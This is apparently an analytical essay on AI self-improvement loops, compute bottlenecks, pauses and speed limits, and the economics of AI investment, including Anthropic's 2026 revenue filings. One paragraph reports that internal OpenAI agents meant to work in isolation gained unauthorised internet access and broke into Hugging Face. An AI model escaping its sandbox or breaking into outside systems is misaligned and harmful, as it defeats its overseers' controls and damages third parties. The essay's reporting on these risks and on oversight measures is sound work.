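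Even the successes have depended on people. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This fits Anthropic's broader view that Claude is good at carrying out experiments but weaker at deciding which ones are worth doing.

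In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential. He argues that agents are good at improving a single score, whereas leading researchers have to make many ideas work together. Each extra agent adds less, because similar models have similar ideas, and people will still decide who gets expensive compute. Lambert gives reasons to expect a low return, but his argument is mostly qualitative and doesn't show that the return is below the threshold.

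One slow step can hold back all the others. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by only about half, so efficiency roughly doubles and then stalls until someone improves the other step. Anthropic has already run into a similar problem because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Compute may be the most important limit. Experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. It might still do so if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, but nobody has settled whether they can.

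### Software and chips

AI could also improve the supply of compute. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) considers three loops and estimates the odds that each could sustain accelerating progress by itself:

| Loop | What AI does | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Develops better training methods and other software | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | about 65% |
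| Chip production | Builds more chips, using robots | about 80% |

Forethought puts the odds at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together and about 90 per cent for all three loops.

These are rough judgements that assume AI has already taken over the work in question. They also leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the overall odds are lower. The loops with the best odds are also the slowest. A company can use better software almost immediately, but better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. The chip loops also need a lot of money, which depends on AI companies' revenue and investors.

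### Tests, speed limits and pauses

People can also add balancing loops on purpose. A company can test each new model and hold it back until it meets a safety standard. Governments could limit how fast capabilities rise, or require a pause when they reach certain levels. Like a thermostat, each loop needs a measurement, a target and a correction that works.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The correction can also come too late, like the shop's deliveries. Suppose a company needs two months to test a model and build safeguards for it. If new models arrive every six months, the safeguards are ready four months before the next one. If new models arrive every month, two more have arrived by the time the safeguards are ready.

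Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores, 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and they could look for better training methods while they waited.

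Pausing is also difficult because a company that stops alone may lose its lead. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification is hard because training runs are easy to hide, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

Withholding a release may also do little to slow the research loop, because releasing a model is not a step in the loop. AI companies use new models internally first, as Chan and colleagues point out. If a company withholds a model that failed a safety test but its researchers go on using it, the model can still help them build its successor. The decision then weakens the loop only indirectly, for example through lost revenue.

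Keeping a model internal doesn't remove the danger either. In July 2026, internal OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To slow the research loop itself, a company would have to restrict what its own staff and agents do with a model. This would reduce the gain of the reinforcing loop, an intervention Meadows ranked above strengthening a balancing loop. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluators to test AI systems before companies use them internally.

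## AI revenue, investment and economic growth

Someone has to pay for the compute that AI research uses. Three loops can bring in the money, and people often discuss them as if they were one:

> Revenue loop: better AI → higher revenue → more compute → better AI
>
> Expectations loop: higher expectations → higher share prices and more funding → more building → higher expectations
>
> Output loop: higher output → more research and capital → higher output

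The revenue loop runs inside a company, the expectations loop through financial markets, and the output loop through the whole economy. One loop can be strong while another is weak. In 2026, for example, at least one AI company's revenue was growing very fast, while AI's effect on economy-wide productivity was hard to detect.

### One company's revenue

Anthropic has applied to list its shares, so it has to publish its accounts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier, according to the filing quoted by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Rijo's figures for the year so far work out as follows:

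| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Growth slowed in both dollar and percentage terms. This could be the upper half of an S-curve, but one quarter of data isn't enough to tell. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

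Whether more data centres would increase Anthropic's sales depends on why its growth slowed. They would if it was short of compute, but they would stand idle if customers were losing interest. The filing points mostly to a shortage. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at a significantly higher price than under its multi-year contracts, which it is unlikely to have done if it had spare capacity. Existing customers were also spending about nine times as much as a year before. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Competition may have forced some of those cuts and discounts.

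So far, customers seem to have paid for most of what Anthropic spends. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. He also interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, which would link the revenue loop to the research loop.

A loop that works for one company may be weaker for the industry, partly because some of a company's new customers may come from its rivals. A single growing company can also buy more chips without much effect on their price, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but prices rise when all the companies buy at once. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve economists found that this had already happened with memory chips.

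### What investors expect

Anthropic's institutional backers put more than $90 billion into the company in the first five months of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That is over five times its third-quarter revenue, so they were paying mainly for revenue they expected later. Such funding pays for chips and data centres. Suppliers' revenue and share prices then rise, and the higher share prices make the next round of funding easier. The loop also works in reverse if share prices fall, because funding dries up, companies order less, suppliers earn less and their shares fall further.

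In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Using a Federal Reserve model of the US economy, he finds that the increase in this spending has raised GDP by only 0.3 per cent. Most of the equipment is imported, so most of the money leaves the country. Adding the effect of rising share prices, which encourage people to spend more, brings the total to 0.6 per cent.

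Even this effect depends on spending continuing to rise. In the third quarter, spending on data centres was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. If the excess rose to 1.6 per cent of GDP and stayed there, the gain from building would level off, leaving GDP about 0.45 per cent higher by the end of 2028 but no longer adding to its growth.

If the building boom ended and the AI share gains disappeared, the same model would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would not be a recession. But Furman's simulations take the changes in building and share prices as given and trace their effects on the economy. They don't estimate how much a fall in share prices would reduce building, or how much the reduced building would then lower share prices, so they don't give the gain of the expectations loop. Furman warns that this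 is just one model.

Debt could make a reversal worse than the model suggests. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that companies increasingly pay for data centres through debt structures that hide the real risk. Lenders who can't tell who would bear the losses may stop lending to sound companies as well as weak ones.

### When growth could explode

Economies have always invested some of their output in machines and research that raise output, yet growth has not exploded. Each extra machine adds less than the last when the number of workers is fixed, and new ideas become harder to find. AI could change this by doing work that only people could do before, because an economy could use its output to add AI workers faster than its population can grow.

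Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one sector speeds up progress in others. Better chips, for example, can run more AI researchers, who then improve both software and chips. Besides this technological loop, the model has an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

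An invented example shows how feedback loops can combine. Suppose AI and machines do half the work in an economy, and their number doubles. Output rises by only about 41 per cent, since √2 ≈ 1.41, and growth slows because each doubling is harder to pay for. Now suppose the extra AI researchers also improve technology enough to raise output by another 41 per cent. Output then doubles in total, since 1.41 × 1.41 ≈ 2, and the economy can afford the next doubling as easily as the last. If the effect on technology is any stronger, growth speeds up.

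In the model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, and the share of tasks that AI does. If AI did 13 per cent of tasks in every sector, growth would become explosive, while at 8 per cent, long-run growth would only double. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in hardware.

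In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. A singularity is the date at which output in the equations becomes infinite. As with the research loop, the equations would stop matching the real economy before then. The six-year result also depends on full automation of software research, which AI companies have not achieved. An economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach a singularity.

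The 13 per cent and six-year figures both rest on the assumption that plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If AI does 13 per cent of the work and the amount of AI labour grows a thousandfold, the simplest form of this assumption implies that output rises about 2.5 times, since 1,000^0.13 ≈ 2.5. But if every product also needs a fixed amount of human work, output can rise by at most 15 per cent, because people still have to do the other 87 per cent of the work (1/0.87 ≈ 1.15).

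Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that AI may take over new tasks fast enough to offset them. In the example, output can at most double if AI does half the work, and at most increase tenfold if it does 90 per cent. Whether they are right therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, and not only on the number of AI workers.

Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that most companies were using AI lightly or not at all, which suggests that it is still spreading slowly through the economy. They thought AI had had only a small effect on overall productivity so far, and that a recent improvement probably had older causes. Furman sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

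### How much the money would have to add

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that combines the research loop with the loops that run through money. AI progress can sustain its own acceleration if three parts add up to more than 1:

| Part | Formula | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Research | qc/(1 − b) | Better AI speeds up research |
| Training | y(t + d) | Output pays for training compute and data |
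| Research compute | yc(e + i)/(1 − b) | Output pays for experiments and for running AI researchers |

Each letter in the formula is an elasticity. The speed of algorithmic progress responds to AI capability (q), the efficiency already reached (b), compute for experiments (e) and compute for running AI (i). Capability responds to efficiency (c), training compute (t) and data (d), and output responds to capability (y). The formula assumes that compute and data build up in proportion to output, which can mean GDP or one company's revenue.

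The rough estimate for the research loop was 0.56, so the other two parts would have to add about 0.44 to bring the total to 1. That 0.44 comes only from the formula, as Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated the two economic parts. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

If the 0.44 all had to come through training compute, each doubling of that compute would have to raise output by about 36 per cent, since 2^0.44 ≈ 1.36. That is far more than any effect on GDP seen so far. According to a figure cited by Davidson and colleagues, the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, yet the effect on productivity is still small. Counting data and research compute would lower the requirement, but probably not by nearly enough.

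Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which makes 36 per cent look small for a single company. But that growth came from more computing capacity and new uses that customers found for AI, as well as from better AI, so it doesn't show how much revenue better AI brings in by itself. To measure y, the company would have to separate these causes.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. If AI became much better at optimising software but not at most other work, the research loop could accelerate while GDP hardly changed.

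Compute has been growing much faster than economic output, partly because chips have become cheaper and partly because companies and investors have put a larger share of the economy's money into AI. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63 per cent of US GDP a year, more than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications. High expectations can raise this share for a while, but five doublings from 2.5 per cent would take it to 80 per cent of GDP. Long before that, spending on AI would have to grow more slowly or AI would have to make the economy grow faster.

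### What could slow the building

Rising chip prices create one balancing loop. Building more AI infrastructure increases demand for chips and raises their price, so the same money buys less compute. High prices also encourage chipmakers to expand production, which weakens this loop after a delay.

Interest rates create another balancing loop. The US economy was already near full employment, with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target, so extra demand tends to raise rates, which may slow other investment before they slow AI. Private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, and spending on factory construction fell by 22 per cent in a year. Furman's figures don't show how much of this the AI boom caused. But if AI investment displaces other useful investment, it weakens the output loop even as the revenue loop grows.

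Data centres also need electricity and land. Cunningham and colleagues list power among the possible limits on compute, along with capital and economic growth. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) describes heated opposition to building them, even though construction is boosting the economy. If each new site turns more people against the next one, permits will become harder to get. A chip shortage rewards companies for making more chips, but no similar incentive reduces opposition to data centres.

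Some people argue that AI will help remove these limits. Forethought gives the chip production loop relatively high odds because it expects AI and robots to do the work of making chips. This argument works well for shortages of labour and skill, but less well for refused permits or loans, because faster work does not change a council's or a bank's decision. Davidson and colleagues themselves say that physical limits on building compute will affect whether and how fast growth accelerates.

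### Ordering too many data centres

Companies that order data centres face the shop manager's problem with a much longer delay. Suppose demand for compute is 100 units and has been doubling every year. A new data centre takes two years to build, so companies order enough to bring capacity to 400.

| Growth in demand | Demand now | After one year | After two years | Capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
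| Keeps doubling | 100 | 200 | 400 | 100% |
| Slows to 50%, then 25% | 100 | 150 | 188 | 47% |

The orders are the same in both cases, and demand never falls, but if demand growth slows, more than half the capacity stands idle. Competition can also leave capacity idle, even when the forecast for the whole market is right. If three companies each expect to win half the customers, together they will build one and a half times the capacity the market needs. Sterman suspected the same kind of neglect among property developers.

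Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months, slightly more than four times the third quarter's revenue. The commitments run over about two decades and would average roughly $45 billion a year, which makes the total less alarming. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The risk is that revenue could fall while the payments stay largely fixed. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time.

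Companies could be overbuilding even though compute is scarce now. The shop in the earlier example was short of stock in the same weeks that its manager ordered too much. A better test would compare all the capacity that companies have on order with the growth in paid use, and check whether use keeps up as each data centre opens. The source of customers' money also matters. A start-up that pays for AI out of its investors' funds adds to an AI company's revenue, but if expectations fell, that revenue could disappear along with the funding. Customers who pay out of the savings or extra sales that AI has brought them are more likely to stay.

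The price of short-term compute could give an early warning of overcapacity. Anthropic was paying more for short-term compute than for compute under long contracts. If short-term compute became the cheaper of the two, capacity would probably be outpacing demand. Investors would lose money, but the research loop might speed up for a while, because researchers could rent the idle machines cheaply and run experiments they can't afford now.
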